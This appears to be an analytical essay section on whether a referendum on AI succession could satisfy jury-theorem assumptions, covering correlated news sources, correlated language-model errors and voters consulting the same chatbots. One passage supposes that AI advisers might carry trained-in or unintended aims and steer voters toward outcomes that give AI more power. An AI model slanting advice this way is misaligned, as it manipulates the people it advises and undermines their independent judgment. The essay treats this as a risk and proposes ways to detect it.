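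Thousands of publishers cover the AI industry, but they can amount to far fewer sources because their coverage repeats itself. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) collected news reports of ties between AI organisations, such as investments, partnerships and incidents. A tenth of the 2,561 publishers supplied about 81% of the reported ties. Yahoo Finance supplied 21% and TechCrunch 17%. Up to 35 documents reported the same tie, such as one between OpenAI and Microsoft in April 2026. These figures measure what publishers produced, not what people read, and most voters don't follow the business press.

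AI companies are another common source. The Reuters Institute's *An Industry-Led Debate* analysed eight months of reporting on AI in six mainstream British outlets and found that industry concerns prompted most of the articles. According to the institute's summary, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, a third of the articles relied on industry sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers, and 12 per cent mentioned Elon Musk. Nearly twice as many articles relied on industry sources as on academics, and six times as many as on government.

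That research dates from 2018, before ChatGPT, and the tone of coverage has changed since. CARMA, a firm that sells media analysis, concluded in *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* that journalists no longer portray AI companies as innovators but mainly as custodians of risk. More critical coverage could still depend on the same few companies for its facts. Reporters have hardly any other way to learn about a model that its developer hasn't released, so if a company misjudged what its own model could do, critical and friendly articles might both repeat the mistake.

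### Different emphases and shared gaps

There is good evidence, however, that coverage of AI varies between countries. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) compared 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East, using 8,924 articles about AI and 4,000 about other topics from 2022 to September 2024. They used two language models to extract the moral of each story, such as a warning about greed or a lesson about progress. North American articles about AI stressed risk and scepticism, while those from the other regions put more emphasis on innovation and cooperation.

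Much of this difference had little to do with AI. A third of North American articles about AI were negative in tone, compared with 13 to 15% elsewhere, but so were 41% of North American articles on other subjects. Once Piper and Pearman allowed for tone, North America's lead in cautionary morals shrank from 15 percentage points to five.

For a jury theorem, the source of the difference matters more than its size. A habit of gloomy reporting is a common cause that isn't evidence. If it affects votes at all, it pushes North American readers towards "no" on AI succession whether or not "no" is correct. A world vote would dilute that influence, since less than 5% of humanity lives in the United States and Canada, but it would give more weight to the more optimistic reporting habits of other regions. It's hard to tell from English-language outlets how far the two influences would offset each other,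 because most people in China or India don't read those outlets.

Within a country, political leanings also affect which dangers people hear about. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, analysed 12,385 articles about harms from AI published in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Among the American articles, 37% of those in left-wing outlets dealt with social, economic or environmental harm, compared with 26% in right-wing outlets. Right-wing outlets wrote more about malicious use, which appeared in 43% of their articles, compared with 36% in left-wing outlets.

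The two sides also covered AI safety failures differently. Right-wing outlets concentrated on AI that might escape control or wipe out humanity, while left-wing outlets were more concerned with systems that don't work well enough, such as a chatbot whose crude safeguards break easily. People who read right-wing outlets might vote against succession because they think AI is too powerful, and people who read left-wing outlets because they think it is too feeble. Evidence that refuted one of those reasons would not refute the other, because they rest on different claims. Voters who differ in this way can be less likely to make the same errors at the same time.

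But in all six countries, journalists gave the least coverage to the same category of risk, the one containing excessive reliance on AI and the loss of human agency. It appeared in about 9% of the articles. Few topics are more relevant to a vote on succession. People who have read little about a subject may fall back on the same first impressions, whatever their politics, and arguing about other risks won't correct those impressions. Coverage may have become fuller since Allaham and colleagues collected their articles, and their sample left out many paywalled ones.

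*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, reports that differences in how European media frame AI accompany differences in public opinion. It also describes state-aligned Chinese media that contain almost no discussion of risk. Such comparisons can't separate the media's influence on readers from readers' tendency to choose media they agree with, or editors' tendency to print what their readers already believe.

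To estimate r for a succession vote, researchers would have to randomly vary what people read or which expert they heard, then count how many changed their answer. That count would still overstate copying in the model's sense, because it would include people persuaded by an expert's good argument as well as those who just adopted the expert's verdict. People persuaded by the argument may be less likely to follow the expert when the expert is wrong.

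### When experts are wrong together

If the public follows many experts, its errors can cancel out only if the experts' errors do. Some evidence about this comes from a forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It asked 169 people to predict developments in AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were specialists in these fields and others were *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate prediction. They had incentives to forecast accurately and to argue persuasively with one another. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025 and found that the specialists and superforecasters had performed about equally well overall.

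The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that specialists and superforecasters both underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more so. Three questions were about the best scores AI models would reach by June 2025 on tests of competition mathematics (MATH), knowledge of many academic subjects (MMLU) and understanding of long texts (QuALITY). According to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), specialists had put the probability of the results that models actually achieved at 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% respectively.

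A probability of 43.5% is barely a mistake, and one surprising test score is weak evidence. But all three surprises happened because language models improved faster than almost anyone in the tournament expected in 2022, so they are closer to one large error than to three small ones. Adding more participants of the same kind would not have removed that error. The two groups had quite different skills, so choosing forecasters from varied backgrounds did not prevent it either.

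In 2022, a broad panel of careful people made the same mistake in predicting AI test scores: they underestimated how fast AI would improve. Deciding who should control the future is a different kind of question, and the experts might have adjusted since, or overcorrected. Still, voters on AI succession would need some idea of what AI systems will be able to do, which is the subject the panel misjudged.

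### Agreement and correlated error

Agreement among voters does not by itself show how much their views come from shared sources. In November and December 2025, YouGov surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans for Anthropic (2026). Losing jobs to AI was the most common fear in every state, and 64% of respondents across the country held it. They could have picked up this fear from the same news, or AI could really threaten many jobs and people could have noticed this separately in their own workplaces.

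Competent voters agree because they are right. If two voters each have competence p and the correlation between their successes is ρ, they give the same answer with probability

1 − 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ).

Two independent voters who are each right 90% of the time therefore agree on 82% of problems. Less competent voters who copy a great deal also agree on 82%, as the following cases show. The last column assumes that the correlation comes from an opinion leader who is as competent as the voters.

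| Competence (p) | Correlation (ρ) | How often two voters agree | Limiting reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 | 82% | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.52 | 82% | 0.75 |
| 0.60 | 0.625 | 82% | 0.60 |

The rate at which voters agree cannot distinguish an almost infallible electorate from one that is wrong two times in five. Telling them apart requires comparing how often two voters are *wrong* together with the (1 − p)² that independence would produce. Both are wrong on 1% of problems in the first row, as independence implies, but on 31% in the last row, where independence would produce 16%. Joint errors can be counted only on problems whose answers have since become known, as in the forecasting tournament, whereas opinion polls about AI record only agreement, however large they are.

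Disagreement is no better as a measure of independence. Suppose 30% of voters would support AI succession whatever they heard, 30% would oppose it whatever they heard, and the remaining 40% copy a single well-known expert. Two voters chosen at random would agree only 58% of the time, the same rate as independent voters with a competence of 0.7. But the committed voters cancel each other out, so the expert's side always wins by 70% to 30%, and the majority is wrong whenever the expert is.

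## What changes when voters take advice from the same few AI systems?

If voters asked the same few AI models about succession, each model would act as an opinion leader for everyone who used it. Unlike a famous expert, who gives everyone the same message in public, a chatbot answers each person in a private conversation that the person started, so its users may feel they have thought the matter through on their own. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) puts the number of major models at three to five and warns that a crowd that consults them could lose most of its diversity.

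### How many people ask

The share of people who use chatbots for news every week rose from 7% to 10% in a year, according to a survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets by the University of Oxford's Reuters Institute. Press Gazette notes that use did not rise in Britain or the United States. In an October 2026 Pew survey of 5,273 American adults, 8% said they were using chatbots to find information about that year's elections, often to learn candidates' positions or check facts (*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information*, 2026). Some people have also asked chatbots whom to vote for, according to NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026).

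Many more people could easily start asking chatbots for voting advice. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, cites another Pew survey in which about half of American adults said they used chatbots, and about 42% of those users searched for information with them. McQue also reports that chatbots recommended candidates and got facts about voting wrong. Users seldom catch such mistakes by checking the source, since only 4% regularly click through to the original articles, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*.

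Even 8% of voters could change the result if they all adopted the same wrong answer about AI succession, unless the other voters were right more than 54% of the time, according to the copying threshold for opinion leaders.

Most people who consult a chatbot won't copy its verdict, but a much weaker influence can change the result of a close vote. Suppose 51% of voters would be right without any advice, half the electorate discusses succession with a chatbot, and the conversation moves one in forty of those people from the right answer to the wrong one. The share of correct votes falls to 49.75%, and the majority is wrong. An effect this small would be hard to measure. A randomised experiment comparing people who had the conversation with people who didn't would need more than 6,000 participants in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it.

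### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Different AI models often make the same mistakes, so voters who use different models offset one another's errors less than they would if the models' mistakes were unrelated. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared multiple-choice answers within two sets of models. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time in the set of 71 models and 42% of the time in the set of 349. If they had picked wrong answers at random, the rates would have been 33% and 13%.

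Models from the same company made more similar errors. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Someone who switches to a more accurate chatbot may therefore make fewer mistakes, but share more of them with people who use other accurate chatbots.

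Asking a second model for its opinion catches fewer mistakes when the two models' errors are positively correlated. Suppose each model is wrong on 20% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of questions. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong on 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 12%. The last column below gives the chance that an answer is wrong when both models agree on it.

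| Correlation between the models' errors | Both wrong | Wrong when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 14% |
| 0.77 | 16% | 18% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |

At a correlation of 0.77, a second opinion that confirms the first reduces the risk of error only from 20% to 18%. Kim and colleagues found the same problem when they used one model to grade others. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked their wrong answers correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

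Their main measure doesn't carry over directly to a referendum, though. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so two models that are both wrong always agree. A more useful measure is how often models are wrong on the same questions. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) comes closer to this. It asked four models yes-or-no questions about ten features of each of 300 writing systems, and all four gave the same wrong answer on 172 of the 3,000 items. Independent models with equal error rates would produce that many unanimous errors only if each were wrong about 49% of the time, barely better than guessing.

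Some questions are harder than others, or have a wrong answer that tempts everyone. When comparing two models, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) adjusts for this by using the other models' answers to estimate how tempting each wrong answer is. That makes sense for testing whether two models are unusually alike. But the cause of a shared error does not matter for a jury theorem, because a wrong answer that every model tends to give misleads all their users together.

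Predictions are a closer match for a vote about the future. Spiro asked three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to estimate the probability of each of 568 events from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and it stayed about the same after Spiro removed questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters for comparison.

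Part of the 0.77 correlation comes from the events themselves. Two forecasters who gave every event a 50% chance would have perfectly correlated errors, because both would be 50 points too low when an event happened and 50 points too high when it didn't. The human figures also come from other research, so the gap between people and models could be smaller than it looks. But the long-term results of AI succession could easily depend on an unforeseeable event, which would mislead the users of every model at once.

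Other evidence suggests that models often make different errors. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026) examined translations by four models from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures. It found 150 passages with at least one major error, and in 132 of them only one model had made a major error. No passage had a major error in all four translations. The judges read only the 278 translations, of a possible 600, that an automatic measure had flagged, so they may have missed some shared errors. Even so, there are many ways to mistranslate a passage but only one way to vote wrongly, so models that give different bad arguments about succession might still lead their users to the same side.

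### Many conversations with one model

Two people who ask the same chatbot the same question may get different answers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) shows that this variation creates little independence. In the study, 15 small models each answered questions calling for rough numerical estimates many times. Across all the questions, the correlation between the errors in two answers was 0.91 when they came from the same model and 0.59 when they came from different models. By the formula for the effective number of voters, thirty answers from different models are equivalent to 1.65 independent ones, and thirty from a single model to about 1.1.

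The correlation between answers from one model fell to between −0.01 and 0.03 once the question and the run of the experiment were held fixed. Like the votes in Dietrich's analysis, the answers are independent given the problem, and averaging more of them can't remove an error they share.

The wording of the instructions also mattered. Some models received different versions in different runs. When only the question was held fixed, answers from the same run of one model had a correlation as high as 0.65, because they shared that run's instructions. Developers similarly add hidden instructions to every conversation with a chatbot. A single sentence in those instructions about how to discuss AI's future would be a common cause of millions of votes without being evidence about succession.

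Chatbots also adapt to the person they are talking to. The Decoder mentions the risk that they reinforce what users already believe and the hope that they expose people to more perspectives. Reinforcement is less worrying for independence than exposure to more perspectives. If a chatbot told both supporters and opponents of succession that they were right, the result would not change. Voters would become more confident without becoming more competent, and whatever had misled them before would still mislead them.

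### Better voters and a worse electorate

An AI adviser, like a human opinion leader, can make each voter more competent and the majority less reliable.

Suppose the shared evidence is sound on 70% of problems, and each voter has a 60% chance of being right on those. On the other 30%, the evidence is misleading and the chance is 40%. A single voter is then right 54% of the time, and the majority of a large electorate is right 70% of the time. Now suppose voters consult one AI system that is right on 65% of problems, and each adopts its answer half the time. Each voter's competence rises from 54% to 59.5%. But so many votes follow the system that the majority is right exactly when the system is, so the majority's reliability drops from 70% to 65%.

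An AI system helps the electorate only if it is right more often than the majority would have been without it, which is a higher standard than beating the average voter. A system that was right on 90% of problems would raise the electorate's reliability to 90%.

Using several systems helps voters less when the systems' errors are correlated. Suppose three systems are each right on 65% of problems, and a third of the voters follow each one. The majority is then right when at least two of the systems are. In the next table, a shared cause gives all three systems the same answer with a probability equal to the correlation between their errors. Otherwise, they answer independently.

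| Advice | Reliability of a large electorate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.70 |
| Three systems, correlation 0 | 0.72 |
| Three systems, correlation 0.5 | 0.68 |
| Three systems, correlation 0.77 | 0.67 |
| One system | 0.65 |

Advice from three independent systems would make this electorate slightly more reliable than no advice. The advantage disappears once the correlation between the systems exceeds about 0.27. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* measured higher correlations between different models on all four of its datasets, from 0.37 to 0.60, although these were for numerical errors, not yes-or-no verdicts.

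AI systems may also share errors with voters, since they learn from what people have written. Spiro compared the subjects on which the models and the Metaculus forecasters tended to predict too high or too low. On questions from before ChatGPT existed, the two patterns had a correlation of 0.87, which suggests that the models learned existing human biases. That figure covers only five subject areas, so it is weak evidence, and the resemblance disappeared in later questions.

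An AI system might be right on exactly those problems where most voters were already right. If voters in the example above adopted this system's answer half the time, each voter's competence would rise to 0.62, but the majority's reliability would stay at 0.70. The winning side's share of the vote would grow from 60% to 80%, on the misleading problems as well as the others. A vote on AI succession held with such advice would therefore produce a much larger majority that was no more likely to be right.

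It is harder to establish whether AI advice has already made people's judgments more alike. Spiro compared the Metaculus community's forecasts on 179 questions shortly before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 with its forecasts on the same questions three months later. The forecasts had moved towards the models' predictions, but they had also moved towards what eventually happened, which explained the shift. They had not become less varied either.

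This is a weak test of what would happen in a referendum. It had only a 23% chance of detecting an influence as large as the one Spiro estimated, and few people could have begun relying on ChatGPT in its first three months. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled and had less reason than most people to defer to the models. On a standard measure of forecasting error, where 0 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 0.25, the community scored 0.084 and the three models scored between 0.16 and 0.18. A community that copied those models would have become less accurate. Newer models are much more capable, so the comparison may differ for them.

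### Competence on questions that are hard to check

An electorate should want to know whether its AI advisers are more reliable than its majority on questions like succession. Developers can test a model on mathematics or programming because they can check the answers, but nobody can check an answer about who should control the future. Models that excel at mathematics or programming may not be good at questions like that.

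*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures how often AI models choose the same proposal as an experienced researcher, using 92 pairs of proposals for research on AI safety. Ten researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed them with a colleague and revised their scores. The test includes only pairs on which a researcher felt strongly confident and gave scores at least two points apart. Other researchers' scores matched these choices an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched them 60% of the time, and the other models' results could be explained by chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

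The models made systematic mistakes. Baig and colleagues found that reversing the order of two proposals could change a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Researchers had included each proposal's starting question in the test, and models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered it, even when instructed not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals had different starting questions. Its overall score of 60% implies it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs.

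In the terms of Dietrich and Spiekermann's theorem, those 18 pairs are difficult problems for the model, and asking it a million times would give the wrong answer on most of them. A referendum would be prone to such errors because many voters would paste the official ballot question into a chatbot with the two alternatives in the same order, so any bias toward the first or second would affect them all.

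The 77% and 60% measure agreement with researchers, not correctness. Before discussing the proposals, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance, so a model that disagreed with them could sometimes have been right. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way.

Models do much better when they can see results. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model designed experiments, received the results from a separate coding agent, and decided what to try next. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human attempts with less than half the computing time of the experts' experiments, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The experiments exposed wrong ideas, which gave the model a chance to drop them.

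A vote on AI succession would involve both kinds of question. People can test whether an AI system can run a power grid without human help, and an AI adviser might answer that question better than most voters could. Judging whether AI systems would value the right things a century after taking over is more like choosing between research proposals, except that researchers eventually find out which proposals worked. AI advisers could make voters better informed about the testable questions while misleading all of them about the systems' future values, which is the question that decides how they should vote.

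### An adviser with a stake in the outcome

In a vote on AI succession, the AI systems advising voters, or systems descended from them, are the proposed successors, whereas on most ballot questions they have nothing to gain or lose. Whether or not an AI system can have interests of its own, its answer depends on how its developer trained it, and the developer has interests too. One company might want its models to sound modest and say that humans should stay in charge, to reassure customers and regulators. Another might be run by people who look forward to succession. A model could also have picked up unintended aims in training and favour whatever gave AI more power.

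A model can lean this way and still be competent. All three models in Spiro's data did better than guessing, but they overestimated the probability of a "yes" outcome by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points.

Suppose an AI system that followed the evidence would be right about succession with probability 0.8, whether the correct answer was "yes" or "no". Its developer's training overrides the evidence half the time and makes it answer "no". It is then right with probability 0.4 if "yes" is correct and 0.9 if "no" is correct. Its average is 0.65, so it still looks competent, but an electorate that followed it would be wrong with probability 0.6 when "yes" was correct.

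People who knew about this lean could allow for it. If they started with no view either way, a "no" from the system would justify only 0.60 confidence that "no" is correct, because the system often answers "no" regardless of the evidence. A "yes" would still justify 0.80 confidence in "yes", since only the evidence could have produced it. People believe testimony that goes against a witness's own interests for the same reason.

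If voters knew that training had given the system a lean of this strength but didn't know its direction, either answer would justify a confidence of only 0.65. Voters would therefore learn more if developers published the rules they train their models to follow on this subject. But published rules would reveal only the leans that developers intended, which may not be the ones to worry about.

A developer could try to stay out of the decision by training its models to present both sides without a verdict. Voters would then have no verdict to copy, which would remove the most direct threat to independence. People can't learn whether succession is right from a reply that would be the same either way, although the facts in it may help them judge for themselves. The choice of facts would still be a common cause of their votes. If every balanced summary left out the same important consideration,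 everyone who relied on one would miss it.

In other disputes, people can avoid a biased adviser by finding one with no stake. A voter who distrusts one company's model can switch to another company's, but that model is also an AI system and may have the same stake in succession. Its developer also faces many of the same customers, critics and regulators. Different companies could independently decide that an outspoken model was bad for business and train their models to give the same answer. Agreement between the models would then reflect commercial caution and provide almost no information about succession.

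A model could be accurate on every question that people can check and still lean strongly toward one answer on AI succession, because the lean comes from the question's subject, not its difficulty. Averaging the model's accuracy over many subjects would hide that lean.

It may be possible to detect a lean without knowing the correct answer. Baig and colleagues discovered the models' sensitivity to order by swapping the proposals and changing nothing else. Researchers could likewise give a model an argument for handing the future to AI systems, and then the same argument with genetically enhanced humans as the successors. If the model's assessment changed, they would know that the successor's identity had affected it. They would still have to decide whether that effect was justified, since there may be good reasons to trust one kind of successor more than the other.

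## Would voters be right about AI succession more often than wrong?

Many things besides a biased adviser could lead most people to the wrong answer about AI succession. The jury theorem for voters who share evidence allows for such failures but still assumes a tendency to competence, meaning roughly that shared evidence helps voters at least as often as it misleads them.

### Misleading evidence as the exception

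Dietrich gives two reasons for expecting most people to be competent. One is that misleading problems are a minority. This depends on which problems we count, since we could make anyone look incompetent by collecting only the problems they get wrong. Dietrich therefore limits the claim to *natural* classes, where picking a problem at random represents a realistic or interesting kind of uncertainty. For example, all criminal trials form a natural class, but trials with misleading evidence don't, because no real court hears only those.

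However, the questions that reach a ballot are not a random sample of public questions. Goodin and Estlund (2004) observe in *The persuasiveness of democratic majorities* that people put an issue to a vote because there is a good case on both sides. Suppose the evidence is sound on 80 out of 100 public questions and misleading on the other 20. On 60 of the sound questions and 5 of the misleading ones, the evidence is so one-sided that everyone agrees and nobody calls a vote. People vote on the remaining 35, and the evidence is sound on only 20 of those, or 57%. A vote on succession would take place only if people disagreed about it, so the lower figure is the relevant one.

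Dietrich also calls being wrong more often than right a rather extreme situation. In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2008) gives a reason to think it is common on contested questions. Democrats and Republicans in Congress often vote against each other. If two parties disagreed on every question, their success rates would add up to 100%, so a party that was right 55% of the time would face one that was right 45%. Estlund argues that if bias and factual error can make a whole party worse than a coin toss, they could do the same to the average member of Congress. Likewise, enthusiasts and sceptics who always take opposite sides on questions about AI can't both be right more often than wrong.

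### Learning from a bad record

Dietrich's other reason is that incompetence is unstable, because people who notice they are usually wrong can reverse their judgments. A person who is right 40% of the time would be right 60% if they always voted against their own conclusion.

Romaniega Sancho (2021), in *On the Probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, doubts that real voters would vote against their own judgment. They would have to know that they were worse than a coin toss, but experiments usually find that people overestimate how often they are right. They would also have to be willing to vote for what seems wrong to them, and many would find another justification for their original choice. Estlund's example supports this doubt. At least one of two permanently opposed parties must be right no more than half the time, but neither starts voting against its own convictions.

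Even an honest and willing voter would need a long record of past results to detect that they were worse than a coin toss. Someone who is right 40% of the time would need about 150 similar questions with known answers to have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, and someone who is right 49% of the time would need about 15,000.

Voters have no track record of judging AI succession, and the vote would not provide feedback in time. If people chose "yes" and regretted it, they might no longer have the power to reverse the decision. If they chose "no", they would see how humanity governed itself afterwards, but not how AI would have done. People can get feedback on narrower questions, as forecasters did when AI models beat their predictions on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. That feedback could correct their expectations of what AI can do, but it would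 not show how well they judge whether AI should take humanity's place.

Another weakness of the reversal argument is that it applies only to a person's average accuracy. The economists who predicted recessions had a good overall record, so they had no reason to reverse their judgments, yet a large panel of them did worse than a single economist. To improve, they would have to reverse only their judgments on the difficult problems, which requires recognising those problems in advance. If voters could recognise misleading evidence about succession in advance, it would hardly mislead them.

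### What kind of question is it?

To estimate how often voters would be right about AI succession, we have to compare it with other questions. We could treat it as another yes-or-no question for the public, like whether to leave the European Union or raise a tax. Someone with a good opinion of democracy might guess that voters get such questions right a little more than half the time. That guess would be hard to prove, since people often still disagree years later about whether the majority was right.

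Voting on AI succession also involves forecasting what a technology will do. We eventually learn whether many forecasts of this kind were right, and skilled forecasters do much better than guessing. But most of the forecasts that anyone has checked cover the next few months or years, while the consequences of succession would unfold over centuries. Most voters would also not be skilled forecasters.

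We could instead count the question of AI succession among judgments about who matters morally. By today's standards, majorities in many societies were wrong for centuries about slavery and women's right to vote. These cases suggest a success rate below one half. They also suggest that people tend to give too little weight to those unlike themselves, which could be a warning against dismissing AI successors. However, enslaved people and women wanted equal standing, not to replace everyone else. An opponent of succession could add that a "yes" gives too little weight to future humans, who can't vote either.

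Suppose voters had been right 55% of the time on public questions, 70% on forecasts and 40% on judgments about moral standing. An official who saw AI succession as a public question or a forecast would then expect voters to be right more often than wrong, while one who saw it as a judgment about moral standing would expect them to be wrong more often than right. The two officials could disagree in this way even if they agreed about every past case.

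Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*, and John Venn described it in 1866. A smoker who runs marathons belongs to two classes with different death rates, smokers and marathon runners, and nothing about the person determines which rate is theirs. Hans Reichenbach, whose common cause principle Dietrich relies on, recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This helps with the smoker, because an insurer may have data on smokers who exercise. For succession, the class that fits all three descriptions contains only one vote, which has never taken place. Any class with enough past cases leaves out much of what makes the question unusual.

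*The reference class problem is your problem too* (Alan Hájek, 2007) separates the metaphysical problem of what the probability of a single case really is from the epistemological problem of which probability should guide our expectations. Hájek argues that the metaphysical problem disappears once we accept that every probability is relative to some condition. Voters can have a 0.55 chance of being right given that succession is a public question and a 0.4 chance given that it is a judgment about moral standing, without contradiction. Hájek concedes that the epistemological problem remains, so anyone deciding whether to trust the result of the vote still has to work out which figure to use.

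Talking about degrees of belief in the individual case may not let us avoid choosing a reference class. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, rejects a proposal of this kind for medicine, arguing that it misidentifies the issue and so doesn't solve it. If an official says "I am 60% confident in these voters", someone can still ask which past cases support that number.

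The choice of reference class probably matters, because the record of moral judgments about outsiders makes it hard to maintain that every reasonable class puts voters' chance of being right above one half.

### Answers that are hard to recognise

Even assuming that voters are right half the time can be too generous. Estlund calls the reason the *disjunction problem* and illustrates it with the story of the blind men who each touch a different part of an elephant. If they were asked whether the animal is an elephant, a coin toss would give the right answer half the time. But "no" covers hippos, rhinos and every other animal, and each man has felt too little to single out an elephant, so they could all reasonably answer "no" and be wrong.

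How often a random choice is right depends on how we count the options. With three options, it is right a third of the time. If we merge two of them into one, it is right half the time, even though voters know no more than before. Most political choices can be regrouped this way. For example, "build the bridge" can mean two lanes or four, now or later. Estlund concludes that we can never simply assume that voters do at least as well as chance.

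The *Stanford Encyclopedia* gives a similar example in which climate experts judge whether the temperature will rise by exactly 2.3 degrees. If it will, their evidence probably fits 2.2 or 2.4 degrees just as well, so they are likely to say "no" and be wrong.

The case for AI succession may depend on several conditions all being true. Suppose succession is right only if AI systems would keep good aims after taking over and their lives would have at least as much value as human ones. Each voter judges each condition correctly with probability 0.7, independently of the other, and votes "yes" only if both seem true. If both are true, a voter correctly votes "yes" with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. If only one is true, a voter correctly votes "no" with probability 0.79. A large electorate of such voters would therefore almost certainly reject succession whether or not it was right.

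The problem gets worse as the number of conditions grows. The table shows the probability that a voter recognises a correct "yes".

| Conditions that must all hold | Each judged correctly with probability 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| 7 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.48 |

With seven conditions, even voters who judge each one correctly nine times out of ten would usually reject a succession that met them all.

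The ballot wording could reverse this. Sutton's idea of succession includes augmented humans as well as AI, and leaves the date open. If the ballot asked whether any such succession should ever happen, "yes" would cover many possible futures, and "no" would be correct only if none of them should happen. Voters might then fail to recognise a correct "no".

The *Stanford Encyclopedia* points out that general competence can survive the disjunction problem, because highly specific claims are rarely true. Suppose "yes" is correct on 10% of questions like this, and voters recognise a correct "yes" with probability 0.49 and a correct "no" with probability 0.85. They would be right 81% of the time, but someone who always voted "no" without reading anything would be right 90% of the time. A high success rate on such questions therefore does not show that voters could recognise a worthy successor if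 there were one.

Estlund suggests that communication could make people competent. The blind men could work out what the animal was by telling each other what they had felt. In a succession vote, researchers who study AI systems' aims and people who have thought about the value of different kinds of lives could explain their conclusions to each other. This might work, but Estlund warns that group discussion can also produce conformity and polarisation.

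### Is there a correct answer?

Voters can be competent only if the question has a correct answer. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* distinguishes logical, empirical and normative facts, where normative facts concern what is valuable or what people ought to do. Whether AI should succeed humanity depends on both empirical and normative facts, as does whether a parliament should spend more on health. Many critics of jury theorems doubt that normative facts exist.

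Estlund replies that he needs moral truth only in a minimal sense. If gender discrimination is unjust, then it is *true* that gender discrimination is unjust, and few people believe that nothing is just or unjust. By the same reasoning, anyone who thinks it would be wrong to hand the future to AI already accepts that there is a truth about it. This answers people who reject all talk of truth in politics, but it doesn't show which side is right or how often voters are.

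Dietrich mentions that an action can also be correct because it best satisfies preferences everyone shares. If a group of friends all want the cheaper of two day trips, the correct choice is whichever trip costs less. People voting on succession don't share a goal like this. Someone who cares only about human beings and someone who cares equally about all minds could agree on every fact about AI and still vote differently. If such values are only preferences, neither voter has made a mistake, and there is no shared correct answer for a majority to find.

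Constructivists, who hold that people create moral facts instead of discovering them, can also supply a standard. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* notes that a norm a society has constructed can serve as the correct answer in a jury theorem, provided the society constructed it before making the decision. A court can be right or wrong about what a country's shared principles imply, even if people created those principles. This view may make voters' competence easier to defend, since people are somewhat familiar with their own society's norms.

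It is less clear that any society already has norms that settle the question of succession. Existing norms developed among people who assumed humans would stay in charge. If people worked out their values about AI successors during the campaign, the debate would help create the standard for judging its result. The correct answer would then depend on the decision process, but jury theorems require it to be independent of that process. A world vote adds the difficulty that different societies may have constructed different norms. A constructivist could instead appeal to what people would agree on under ideal conditions. That standard doesn't depend on the actual vote, but voters have no special familiarity with it.

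According to the *Stanford Encyclopedia*, the problem is often that the question is unclear. In a presidential election, voters may wonder whether to choose the candidate who would best promote the public good or the one who would best satisfy citizens' preferences. Voters could similarly read "Should AI succeed humanity?" as asking whether succession would benefit people now alive, whether it would be best for all future minds, or merely whether it would be permissible. A more precise ballot could remove the ambiguity. But the more precisely it described an acceptable succession, the more specific "yes" would become, and the harder it would be to recognise when "yes" was correct.

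If no correct answer exists, jury theorems don't apply to the vote, and its supporters would have to defend it as a fair procedure. Estlund doubts that fairness is enough, because a coin toss also gives everyone an equal chance of influencing the outcome, since no one has any. He thinks we prefer votes partly because we expect people's views to be a better guide than a coin toss.

### Evidence that fits both answers

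There could be a correct answer that nobody has the evidence to find. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* describes a strong form of this underdetermination, based on cases discussed by Hélène Landemore, in which even all future evidence leaves the answer open. AI succession might be such a case, for example if its rightness depended on whether the successors had experiences and no test could establish this.

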